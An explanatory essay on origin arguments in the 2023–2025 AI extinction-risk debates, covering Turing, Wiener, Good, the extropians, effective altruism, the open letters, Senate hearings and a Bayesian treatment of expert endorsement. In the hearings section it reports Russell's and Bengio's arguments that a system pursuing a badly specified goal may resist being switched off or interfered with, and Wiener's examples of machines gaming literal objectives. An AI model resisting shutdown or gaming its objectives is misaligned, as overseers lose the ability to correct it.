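# Arguments from origins in the AI regulation debates, 2023 to 2025

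## Two accounts of where the extinction warning came from

Between 2023 and 2025, politicians in the United States and Britain debated whether to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Part of that debate concerned extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future. People disagreed about whether the risk was real and about where the idea came from. Critics traced it to a small network of futurists and online communities, and told reporters and lawmakers to discount it for that reason. Advocates traced it to Alan Turing and other founders of computing. Both sides were making origin claims, which are arguments that a view deserves more or less trust because of where or whom it came from.

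Both histories were represented on 6 December 2023 at the eighth AI Insight Forum, part of a series of meetings between senators and invited experts held by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, gave the first hour to the long-term risks of AI and the second to possible solutions. In a paper submitted beforehand, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) quoted the one-sentence warning that many researchers and executives had signed that May, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In the next sentence he wrote that Turing, "the founder of computer science", "viewed the problem as insoluble".

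Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, gave the same senators a different account of the warning's origin. In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023) credited the "original risk scenarios" to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and noted that those scenarios had drawn criticism. She likened the fear of "God-like AI" to the old fear that the Large Hadron Collider would make a black hole and destroy the Earth. She wrote that "dogmatic narratives" should not crowd out practical discussion.

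Russell and Omaar were not answering each other, and Omaar's account is a mild example of an argument from origins. She proposed an institute to watch for signs of human-level AI, and she did not ask anyone to ignore Bostrom and Yudkowsky because of who they were. Other critics were much harsher in the press.

A third participant, Malo Bourgon, complicates the picture. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded in 2000. If the warning came from a subculture, MIRI was at its center. Yet in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) twice quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and mentioned neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom.

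### Three camps and what they wanted

The AI safety camp is the research and advocacy community concerned with catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Its members generally wanted governments to check the most capable systems before companies released them. Russell asked senators to put the burden of proof on developers, as regulators already do for nuclear power, aviation and medicines, and to remove from the market any system that copied itself or broke into other computers. Bourgon went further, asking for a federal office to license frontier AI development (work on the most capable general-purpose models), a registry of advanced chips, and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe.

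The AI ethics camp worked on present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation. It also wanted regulation, often strict, but of systems already in use and the companies that sold them. It typically demanded disclosure of training data, remedies for people wronged by automated decisions, and protection for workers. Many in this camp thought talk of extinction competed with these issues for legislators' attention.

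Accelerationists wanted companies to develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation. Some belonged to an online movement called "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was their best-known ally. They thought a licensing office would slow progress and help the few companies large enough to meet its requirements.

Before the December forum, Axios (2023) reported hearing two recurring complaints, that "doomsday scenarios" distracted from nearer risks and that they were a fear tactic to entrench bigger players. The distraction complaint was common among AI ethicists and the entrenchment complaint among accelerationists, though each camp freely used the other's. The two camps wanted nearly opposite things from government, but they shared an opponent and told overlapping stories about that opponent's past. The ethics version used the acronym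 TESCREAL, for seven ideologies that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group together, while accelerationists preferred the word "cult".

Many people and groups fit none of the three camps. Examples include Omaar's think tank and Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and investor who took part in the same forum. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) complained of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe".

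### Turing, Wiener and Good

The scientific account rests on a few short texts, and their claims are narrower and odder than the ones people cite them for.

Turing's account comes from *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk he gave on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester in which a panel discussed a guest's presentation. His main subject was whether a machine could think. He answered the objection that results in mathematical logic prevent any computing machine from matching the full intelligence of a human being. He also sketched a machine that would learn from experience. It had a "pleasure" signal that tended to fix its present character and a "pain" signal that disrupted it, so that a teacher could shape it by reward and punishment.

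Turing waited until near the end to suppose, for the sake of argument, that such machines were possible, and to ask what would follow. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He then said, in the line that Russell put before the Senate, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." He compared the outcome to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872, in which a society has destroyed most of its machines.

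Turing did argue that machines could come to think, that they would overtake people, and that people should expect to lose control. He did not argue that the machines would kill anyone. He did not explain what they would want or how they would take over, and he did not call for a halt or a law. Russell's word "insoluble" goes beyond the talk, since Turing never presented control as a problem that better design might or might not solve. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a different talk from the same year, in which Turing did consider one safeguard, turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he thought, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He called the prospect a danger that could "give us anxiety", though the harm he described there was to human pride.

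Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made a fuller argument that does not depend on machines becoming cleverer than people. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with a draughts program that learned from its own games and, after ten to twenty hours of play, could beat the person who wrote it. The programmer of a learning machine therefore no longer knows in detail what it will do. Machines also act faster than people can follow, so an operator may understand a mistake too late to stop it.

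Wiener then added that machines may follow their instructions too literally. A program that runs a bottle factory for maximum output may bankrupt the owner by making bottles that can't be sold. A machine that learns war from a war game may win on points at the cost of the nation's survival, if the rules of the game leave survival out. His best-known advice was therefore to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He wrote that as machines improved, the machine dominance Butler had foreseen "comes nearer and nearer".

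Wiener's argument is much closer to what safety researchers argued in 2023 than anything in Turing is. In his own statement, Russell described systems that pursue badly specified objectives and called this the King Midas problem. But Wiener also expected the brain to stay ahead of the machine at some level "for a long time at least". He proposed no rules, only that people make a greater effort of imagination before using new powers.

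I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing at Bletchley Park, supplied the step in the argument that later writers relied on most. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

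People who cite Good as an early alarm seldom mention that his 1965 paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He guessed that the machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but conceded that its value could be negative because the human race might become redundant. On the policy question, Good's 1965 position is closer to Andreessen's than to Bourgon's. He seems to have changed his mind later. According to his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, he wrote in an unpublished 1998 note that he suspected an ultraintelligent machine would lead to human extinction.

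Good also found it curious that the point about control was "made so seldom outside of science fiction". Turing and Wiener both referred to Butler, so the respectable lineage includes a novelist among its early sources.

### From the extropians to effective altruism

The other account starts in the 1990s with the extropians, a group of libertarian-leaning technological optimists who discussed life extension, nanotechnology and machine intelligence on an online mailing list. Max More, who founded the movement, recalled in a comment at Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, that Bostrom and Yudkowsky "were participants, among many others". *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a searchable archive, reproduces a list of notable members that includes the economist Robin Hanson and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI as an academic field.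 *A double feature on the Extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its writer's surprise at how much of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk was already present in the extropians' discussions.

Yudkowsky's path out of the list is well documented. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to November 1996, when he was 17. It dates the first message on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and other far-off technologies, to February 2000, and the founding of his Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, to that July. A participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes SL4 as a split from the extropians by people who wanted to talk coherently about the most shocking ideas. Yudkowsky at first meant his institute to hasten superhuman AI, but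 later came to think such a machine would probably be lethal unless somebody solved the problem of controlling it. In 2009 he launched LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI, and the people around it became the rationalist community.

Bostrom brought the subject to academics and general readers. His *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a machine far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking could escape human control and determine humanity's future. Meanwhile, effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, had grown up partly in Oxford, around philosophers who knew Bostrom's work. Many of its members adopted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. On that view, even a small chance of extinction matters more than many other problems. EA brought donors to the subject, including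 the foundation Open Philanthropy, as well as young people looking for useful careers.

Sam Bankman-Fried had gone into finance in order to give his earnings away, a choice that effective altruist (EA) organisations promoted. By early 2022 the charitable arm of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, was offering large grants for work on AI and pandemics. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, about a month before the Senate forum. Effective altruists claimed to be unusually careful judges of consequences, and prominent members had vouched for him. The letters "EA" now reminded many people of a fraud, although the case had no bearing on what AI might do. *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) included the collapse in a seven-part history that runs from the 1990s mailing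 list through cryptocurrency and effective altruism to the AI risk debate. A curious journalist in 2023 could find this version of the subculture account ready-made.

Critics tend to leave out that the extropians did not generally advocate caution. In the same comment, More called the precautionary principle "disastrous" and presented his own "Proactionary Principle" as the alternative. Accelerationists could trace their views to the list as easily as "doomers", a dismissive label for people who warn of AI catastrophe.

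### The links in dispute

Most of the facts in the two accounts are compatible. Turing, Wiener and Good were writing decades before the mailing list existed. Wilks was already tracing superintelligence to Good and Turing in a public lecture in 2019, so nobody revived their work for a regulatory fight. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* set Bostrom's ideas beside Good's passage on the intelligence explosion. But between Good's paper and the arrival of ChatGPT, much of the sustained work on the idea came from people with ties to the extropians, LessWrong or Bostrom.

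The two accounts disagree about how the idea reached those who argued for regulation in 2023. Safety advocates say that scientists examined the machines and drew their own conclusions. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told senators in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that advances in deep learning had led all three of them to revise their estimates of when AI would reach human-level competence. LeCun still rejected the extinction warning, so revising the estimate did not necessarily lead to accepting it. Critics say that the subculture worked out the scenarios, EA donors paid for the organisations, and the eminent professors joined late and lent their names.

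Russell's statement partly supports both accounts. The main text refers to Turing, while a footnote on how humans might lose control lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside Russell's own book and one by the physicist Max Tegmark. The footnote shows that Russell knew Bostrom's work and thought it worth a senator's time, but not whether Bostrom persuaded him or only described a danger Russell had already seen. For the same reason, the fact that two people belonged to the same mailing list is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

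The answer probably also differs from person to person. The subculture account describes MIRI fairly accurately, regardless of whom Bourgon chose to quote. Applying it to Bengio and Hinton, who had spent their careers building neural networks, requires much more evidence than critics usually offered. Both groups warned of extinction in 2023, so speakers could cite whichever one helped them raise or lower the warning's standing.

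### Timeline of the cases

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. |
| 6 June 2023 | Andreessen publishes "Why AI Will Save the World", in which he calls the AI risk movement a cult. |
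| 25 July 2023 | Bengio, Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testify to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. |
| 13 October 2023 | Politico reports on AI fellows in Washington whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy's money. |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announces its own AI Safety Institute. |
| 6 December 2023 | Schumer holds the forum on "doomsday scenarios". |
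| 2 February 2024 | A House of Lords committee publishes its report on large language models. |
| April 2024 | Gebru and Torres publish their full TESCREAL paper, after a year of talks and articles on the theme. |
| April 2024 | The US Commerce Department names Paul Christiano, a safety researcher with ties to EA, head of AI safety at the federal institute. |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models. |
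| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. |
| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower law on transparency for frontier developers. |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump, whose AI adviser is the investor David Sacks, signs an executive order against state AI laws. |

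## When an argument from origins holds, and how its effect on policy can be judged

A belief's origin doesn't settle whether the belief is true. The extinction warning could be right even if it began among the extropians, as critics said, and wrong even if it began with Turing, as advocates said. Philosophers call the mistake of treating origin as decisive the genetic fallacy. *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan 2019) traces the term to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who coined it in 1934. Four years later Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, warned against confusing where a theory came from with whether it was well supported. He was writing in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin, and he apparently wanted to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own.

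The fallacy has appeared in earlier debates over regulation. The philosopher Maarten Boudry describes how the tobacco industry, when Western countries considered smoking bans, pointed out that such bans originated in Nazi Germany. German researchers of that period also found that smoke harms bystanders, and this is true regardless of the regime they lived under. A flattering origin doesn't show that an idea is true either. Srinivasan borrows the word "vindicatory" for histories that make an idea look better, and the one that traces the warnings of 2023 back to Turing is an example.

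### Debunking

Some origins do matter, though. If a man decides what to believe by flipping a coin, he has no good reason for his belief, and once he learns how he came by it he ought to give it up. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, uses this example to explain how an argument from origins can be sound. His own subject is moral beliefs that evolution may have shaped, but the form is general, and he sets it out in two premises:

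- Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
- That process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.

If both hold, the person's belief is unjustified. Philosophers call this debunking. An origin counts against a belief when the believers would have held it whether or not it was true. Kahane's plainest case is a doting mother who thinks whatever her son does is admirable, and would still think so if he did the opposite.

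The premise about causes is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some irrelevant causes in its history. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but nobody doubts relativity for that reason. Kahane mentions a speculation that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the disease first drew Marx to the subject, he may later have found good reasons for his ideas and kept believing them for those reasons. To debunk a belief, a critic has to show that an irrelevant cause fully explains it and that evidence played no part. Showing that a researcher first met the idea of AI extinction on LessWrong isn't enough, because the argument depends on why the researcher still believes it.

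A causal explanation of a belief can also justify it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, Bengio's explanation for changing his mind, that deep learning had advanced faster than he expected, gives both a cause of his new view and a reason for it.

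Srinivasan doubts that debunking can do what its users want. To say that someone formed a belief badly, a critic must first describe how she formed it, and the two sides usually disagree about that too. Srinivasan uses her own feminism as an example. A critic says that she believes what left-wing teachers taught her, while she says that she reflected on women's experiences, including her own. Nobody can decide which description is right without taking a view on feminism. The AI debate has the same difficulty. A critic thinks a rationalist is repeating what his friends believe, while the rationalist thinks he has followed an argument about machines with badly specified goals.

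Origins can still be useful as evidence, but this favours facts that both sides can check, such as whether people outside the community reached the same conclusion by another route. Critics' beliefs have origins too, and Kahane notes that a debunking explanation may be available for each side of a dispute. Kahane also describes debunking as "purely negative". It can take away someone's reason for believing a claim, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe the opposite.

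### Testing an appeal to authority

An appeal to authority is support for a claim that rests on the standing of those who endorse it. Logic textbooks long listed it as a fallacy. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, treats it instead as a reasonable argument that new information can defeat. An expert in a subject says that something within that subject is true, so we may provisionally accept it. Walton supplies six questions that a listener should put to any such argument, and applied to the extinction warning they go roughly as follows:

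- How credible is this person as an expert?
- Is the claim within the person's field? A pioneer of neural networks knows how they learn, but may know little about how governments or armies would respond to them.
- What did the person actually say? Turing, for instance, did not predict extinction.
- Is the person reliable and honest?
- Do other experts agree? The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award did not.
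- What evidence does the opinion rest on?

Walton treats bias as a subquestion of an expert's credibility, and origin claims properly belong under it. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock between a rebutter, which gives a reason to think a claim false, and an undercutter, which removes a reason to think it true. If an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes that reason, but the object may still be red. Proof that an expert is biased is also an undercutter, because it removes the reason to accept a claim on the expert's word without showing that the claim is false.

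Walton also worried about who bears the burden of proof. Some critical questions defeat an argument as soon as someone asks them, while others carry no weight until the questioner brings evidence. A question about bias surely needs evidence, because otherwise anybody could silence any expert by asking about their funding.

Advocates sometimes invite scrutiny of a belief's origins. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* discusses arguments that a belief is probably true because its truth best explains why people hold it. Someone who tells a senator that so many leading scientists would not be worried over nothing is making this kind of argument. A critic who then offers a different explanation for the worry is disputing a premise of that argument.

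When one expert has endorsed a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman (2001) shows this with probabilities in *Experts*. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A listener who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers, however many there are. The same holds for partial copying. If a second expert follows the first 40 per cent of the time, whether the first is right or wrong, the second adds nothing. The second expert can add evidence by researching the claim separately, or by hearing the first one's reasons, looking hard for flaws and finding none.

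In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind this proof is not true in general and that the proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Who counts as a mere follower is debatable. Someone who is good at choosing whom to follow provides some evidence, but Goldman's formula can account for that, because a good chooser is more likely to end up agreeing with someone who is right.

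### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a reader initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the extinction risk is serious, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert would endorse the warning with probability 0.6 if it is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. If the expert endorses it, the reader multiplies the odds by the ratio of those probabilities, which is 2.

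| What the reader learns | Odds that the risk is serious | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One expert endorses the warning | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Two experts endorse it independently | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two experts endorse it, but one merely copies the other | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Two endorse it independently and a third declines | 16 to 63 | 20% |
| The endorsers would have warned in any case | 1 to 9 | 10% |

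The expert who declines has a surprisingly large effect. Such an expert declines with probability 0.4 if the warning is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, so the reader multiplies the odds by four sevenths. That undoes most of what the second endorsement added. A published list of signatories leaves these people out, and a reader who sees only the list will overestimate how much it proves. (Someone who never received the letter has not declined, of course, and most people who don't sign things are simply busy.)

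In the last row, the critic's argument succeeds completely. The group would have issued its warning whether or not AI was dangerous, so the ratio is 1 and the warning doesn't change the reader's estimate. The estimate returns to 10 per cent, not zero, because the reader's original reasons for it remain. Critics in these debates often spoke as if exposing the source of the warning had shown the danger to be imaginary, but the calculation doesn't support that conclusion.

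Advocates who cite authorities face a matching limit. Two experts' endorsements raise a reader's confidence in a warning to 31 per cent only if the experts judged independently, and experts in one field seldom do so entirely. Suppose that once the first expert has endorsed the warning, the second does so with probability 0.8 if the warning is right and 0.6 if it is wrong. The second endorsement then raises the reader's confidence from 18 to about 23 per cent. This partial dependence seems a more realistic assumption for colleagues who read each other's work than either full independence or copying. Goldman adds that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger one, so neither side can win the argument by counting its experts.

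The same reasoning applies to people who dismiss the warning. If an investor would have called it nonsense whether or not it was true, the dismissal is no evidence either way.

Most of the disagreement is about the 0.6 and the 0.3. A critic who thinks rationalists would always have predicted doom sets the two numbers equal. An advocate who thinks scientists seldom raise false alarms about their own life's work puts the second number well below 0.3. The formula doesn't determine who is right, but it shows that they need evidence about these two numbers.

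### Descent, funding and profit

Critics of the warning often ran together three claims that need different evidence.

The descent claim is that an idea comes from a discredited doctrine. For this to count against the idea, a critic has to trace it to the particular people who hold it now and show that the new argument still depends on the bad part of the old doctrine. *How Genealogies Can Affect the Space of Reasons* (2020) uses the term "continuity failure" for a related weakness, where someone infers a practice's current purpose from its original one, although the conditions that produced it have gone. If a present-day argument for AI safety works without any premise about, say, improving the human species, then it is irrelevant that an intellectual ancestor held that premise. If the argument depends on the premise without stating it, the critic has found an important flaw, but the flaw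 is in the argument itself and anyone could point it out without the history.

The funding claim is that the people who hold the view are paid by one network and so don't count as independent voices. This claim has better support from research on experts. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A gap that wide is a good reason to ask who paid, but it doesn't show why the conclusions differed. Companies might have pressured researchers, or sponsored only the drugs that already looked promising.

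A critic making the funding claim about AI therefore needs dates as well as grant records, because a researcher who warned of extinction years before receiving a grant did not adopt the view to get it. Funding can still affect what legislators hear without changing anyone's mind. A foundation might look for people who already believe in the risk and pay for them to work near legislators. A legislator who hears five of them and counts five separate opinions is mostly seeing the result of the foundation's selection. The legislator should count them as fewer voices without treating their arguments as worthless.

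The profit claim is that the holders of a view stand to gain from the rules they ask for. Economists use the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for cases where sincere campaigners and profiteers want the same ban. Evidence for the claim has to show what a particular rule would cost a particular company, what it would cost the company's rivals, and whether the company still supports the rule in a version that would hurt its own business. The claim fits some people who warned of extinction much better than others. A large developer might well gain from a licence that small competitors can't afford, but it is harder to see what it would gain from the international halt on smarter-than-human AI that Bourgon proposed.

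Nonprofits and professors have interests as well. Goldman warns that a whole field may exaggerate its findings to attract money, and that outsiders will struggle to notice. Companies that wanted no rules had an obvious stake in the opposite conclusion. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, observes that people often reject what others tell them by attributing biases to them. As his title implies, the people doing this may be biased too. Even a proven motive affects only how far to trust someone's word, and a self-interested company can still propose a sensible rule.

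### Three signs of influence on policy

An argument's quality doesn't determine whether it changes the law. Srinivasan finds in Nietzsche, Michel Foucault and others a way of studying ideas by their effects, including whose power they help to entrench, while setting aside whether they are true. Three signs can help show how origin claims and appeals to authority affected AI policy in each case.

One sign that an argument from origins affected policy is that its claim is repeated in an official text, such as a law, veto message, committee report or executive order. An interview or social media post by an official is weaker evidence, because officials say many things to the press that they never act on. Evidence that a witness submits is not the government's own reasoning. For example, Russell's statement to senators mentioned Turing, which shows what Russell thought would persuade them. The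 official text must also contain the claim itself. A governor who rejects a bill as too costly has not endorsed the view that its supporters belong to a cult.

Another sign that an argument from origins affected a decision is that the decision moved in the direction the people making the argument wanted. Checking this requires a record of what the government was doing beforehand and an understanding of what each group wanted. AI ethicists and accelerationists both attacked the origins of the extinction warning, but a decision to leave AI companies alone would have pleased only the accelerationists.

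The last sign, and the hardest to establish, is that no other explanation is sufficient. Governments had plenty of other reasons to act as they did, including company lobbying, competition with China, the cost of enforcement and the arrival of new ministers or a new president. The test is whether a government would have made the same decision if nobody had mentioned cults or Turing. This resembles debunking, applied to a government's decision instead of a person's belief.

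If all three signs are present, it is reasonable to say that the argument influenced the decision. If an official text repeats the claim but lobbying alone would explain the decision, officials may have used the claim only to justify publicly a decision they had already made. If the decision matched what the argument supported but no official text mentions the claim, the match may be a coincidence. Private conversations leave few records, so a missing sign doesn't prove that an argument had no effect, but anyone who says it had one still needs evidence.

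## The open letters and Senate hearings of 2023: citing Turing, Hinton and Bengio

In 2023 safety advocates relied more on living scientists than on historical figures such as Turing. They published two open letters signed by prominent researchers, and several signatories then made the case to the Senate. Neither letter mentions Turing. Russell cited Turing's warning to the senators, while Hinton and Bengio argued mainly from the recent capabilities of neural networks.

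### The pause letter

The first letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark founded with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Fortune (2023). The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March and widely reported a week later. It called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. It also called for a dedicated regulator, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) added that the letter did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general or to switch off systems already on the market.

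A footnote in the letter lists twelve works as evidence of "profound risks to society and humanity". They range from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and books by Russell and Tegmark, where a critic could find signs of the subculture, to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper by AI ethics scholars, who publicly rejected the letter within days. The drafters also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review might at some point be important before training new systems, and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

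Bengio and Russell both signed. Bengio's institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The best-known signatory was Elon Musk, who was setting up his own AI company at the time. Critics said he wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up. Early copies of the list also named people who had never signed, including LeCun, who replied that he disagreed with the letter's premise.

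The institute eventually counted more than 31,000 signatures, but anyone could add a name, so the total is weak evidence of expert opinion. No major lab announced a pause.

### Hinton's departure and the sentence on extinction

On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75 and had not signed the pause letter. His warning impressed people partly because he was casting doubt on his own life's work and no longer had an employer to promote.

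Hinton's reasons concerned the machines and didn't depend on the extropians or on longtermism. He had thought that AI more capable than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he now estimated 5 to 20 years. He argued that digital systems have advantages over brains because many copies of a program can learn from different data at once and share the results, and because a program can outlast its hardware.

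Four weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published what became the most quoted statement of the year. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Because the statement contains no argument, probability or policy, people who disagreed about all three could sign it, and readers had little to assess except who had signed it.

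The Center for AI Safety used its signatories' prominence to promote the statement. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) carried the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn" and sorted the signatories by distinction. It listed Hinton and Bengio as Turing Award winners and the two most cited computer scientists, and Russell and Peter Norvig as having written the standard AI textbook. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed, and the Center noted that leaders at Meta had not. It also said it had verified each signature by email or personal contact, which the pause letter's organisers had failed to do at first.

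In the release, the organisers sometimes described the signatures as a warning, but elsewhere they made the stronger claim that the coalition was "establishing the risk of extinction" as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can show that many experts are worried, but not that they are right. Martin Hellman, a third Turing Award winner on the list, won his prize for cryptography, so his award is little evidence that he knows about neural networks.

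The statement's preamble was more modest. The organisers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and said they hoped to "open up discussion", according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, telling the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". As an attempt to make the subject respectable, the statement worked quickly. Within two months, three of its signatories were explaining it to a Senate subcommittee.

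### The July hearing

Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified on 25 July to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Before they spoke, its chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, called them "three true experts" and one of the most distinguished panels he had seen in Congress (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He introduced Bengio as a godfather of AI and described the written testimony as "objective, fact-based views" of dangers that might include human extinction.

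Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, asked how people could keep power forever over machines more capable than themselves. He wrote that Turing had "answered this question in 1951" and quoted his line about machines taking control. He then compared humanity's response to an out-of-office reply sent to aliens who had emailed to say they were coming. In the next paragraph he quoted the extinction statement and noted that all three witnesses had signed it.

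In July Russell called Turing's remark a warning that people had largely ignored. At the December forum he went further, claiming that Turing had thought the problem could not be solved.

Most of Russell's case did not depend on Turing. He argued that developers cannot explain how large language models work inside, that a system pursuing a badly chosen objective may resist interference, and that training on human writing may give a model human goals that nobody can inspect. He also gave reasons for less alarm. He doubted that more data and computing power alone would produce general intelligence, and thought several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing. He admitted that nobody could yet write a rule prohibiting only the systems that pose an existential risk, so he proposed more ordinary measures: licences for developers, a new agency and a way to shut systems down.

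Bengio, by contrast, cited Turing to show AI's progress rather than its danger. In the test that Turing proposed in 1950, a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation, and Bengio said that AI had essentially reached that point. He told the senators that he had previously expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now thought it plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. He wrote that the methods behind ChatGPT were not revolutionary, but that the gain from applying them with so much data and computing power had caught him "off-guard".

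Bengio then gave the senators an argument they could assess without relying on his reputation. He said that a developer specifies a goal and a capable system finds a way to achieve it, but nobody can write a goal that covers every circumstance, just as nobody can write a contract without loopholes. A system that has to stay switched on to reach its goal therefore has a reason to resist being switched off. Bengio acknowledged that this sounded like science fiction, but called it "sound and real computer science". He asked for licences, independent audits, registration of the largest models and an international treaty.

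In his opening remarks, Amodei mentioned that autonomous models might threaten humanity, then spent his time on biological weapons. He cited neither Turing nor the extinction statement. Over six months, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had studied whether AI could supply the specialised knowledge that such weapons require. They found that current tools could fill in some of the missing steps, though unreliably, and he expected systems to be able to fill in all of them within two or three years. The letters had offered no evidence of this kind, but his own company had produced it, and the senators had to take much of it on trust.

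The subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, did ask about financial interests. Amodei agreed that reports of a $300 million investment by Google in Anthropic, for a stake of at least 10 per cent, were "broadly correct". Hawley was worried about the power of a few large companies and wanted them regulated, so he saw the investment as a reason to pass a law.

In his first response to the witnesses, Blumenthal took up Russell's joke about the email and called it "a siren blaring for everyone to hear". He also retold Russell's story about Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who in 1933 dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". He brought up Robert Oppenheimer, the subject of a film released that week, but did not mention Turing.

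### The forum on doomsday scenarios

Schumer put the warning on the Senate's agenda within weeks of the extinction statement, when he announced his Insight Forums in June. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* quotes him citing experts who predicted that the world could be "wholly unrecognizable" within a few years, and lists "guarding against doomsday scenarios" among the planned topics. Andreessen, an opponent of the warning, took part in the second forum, as the US Senate's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* records. Tegmark submitted five policy recommendations to the same session in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023).

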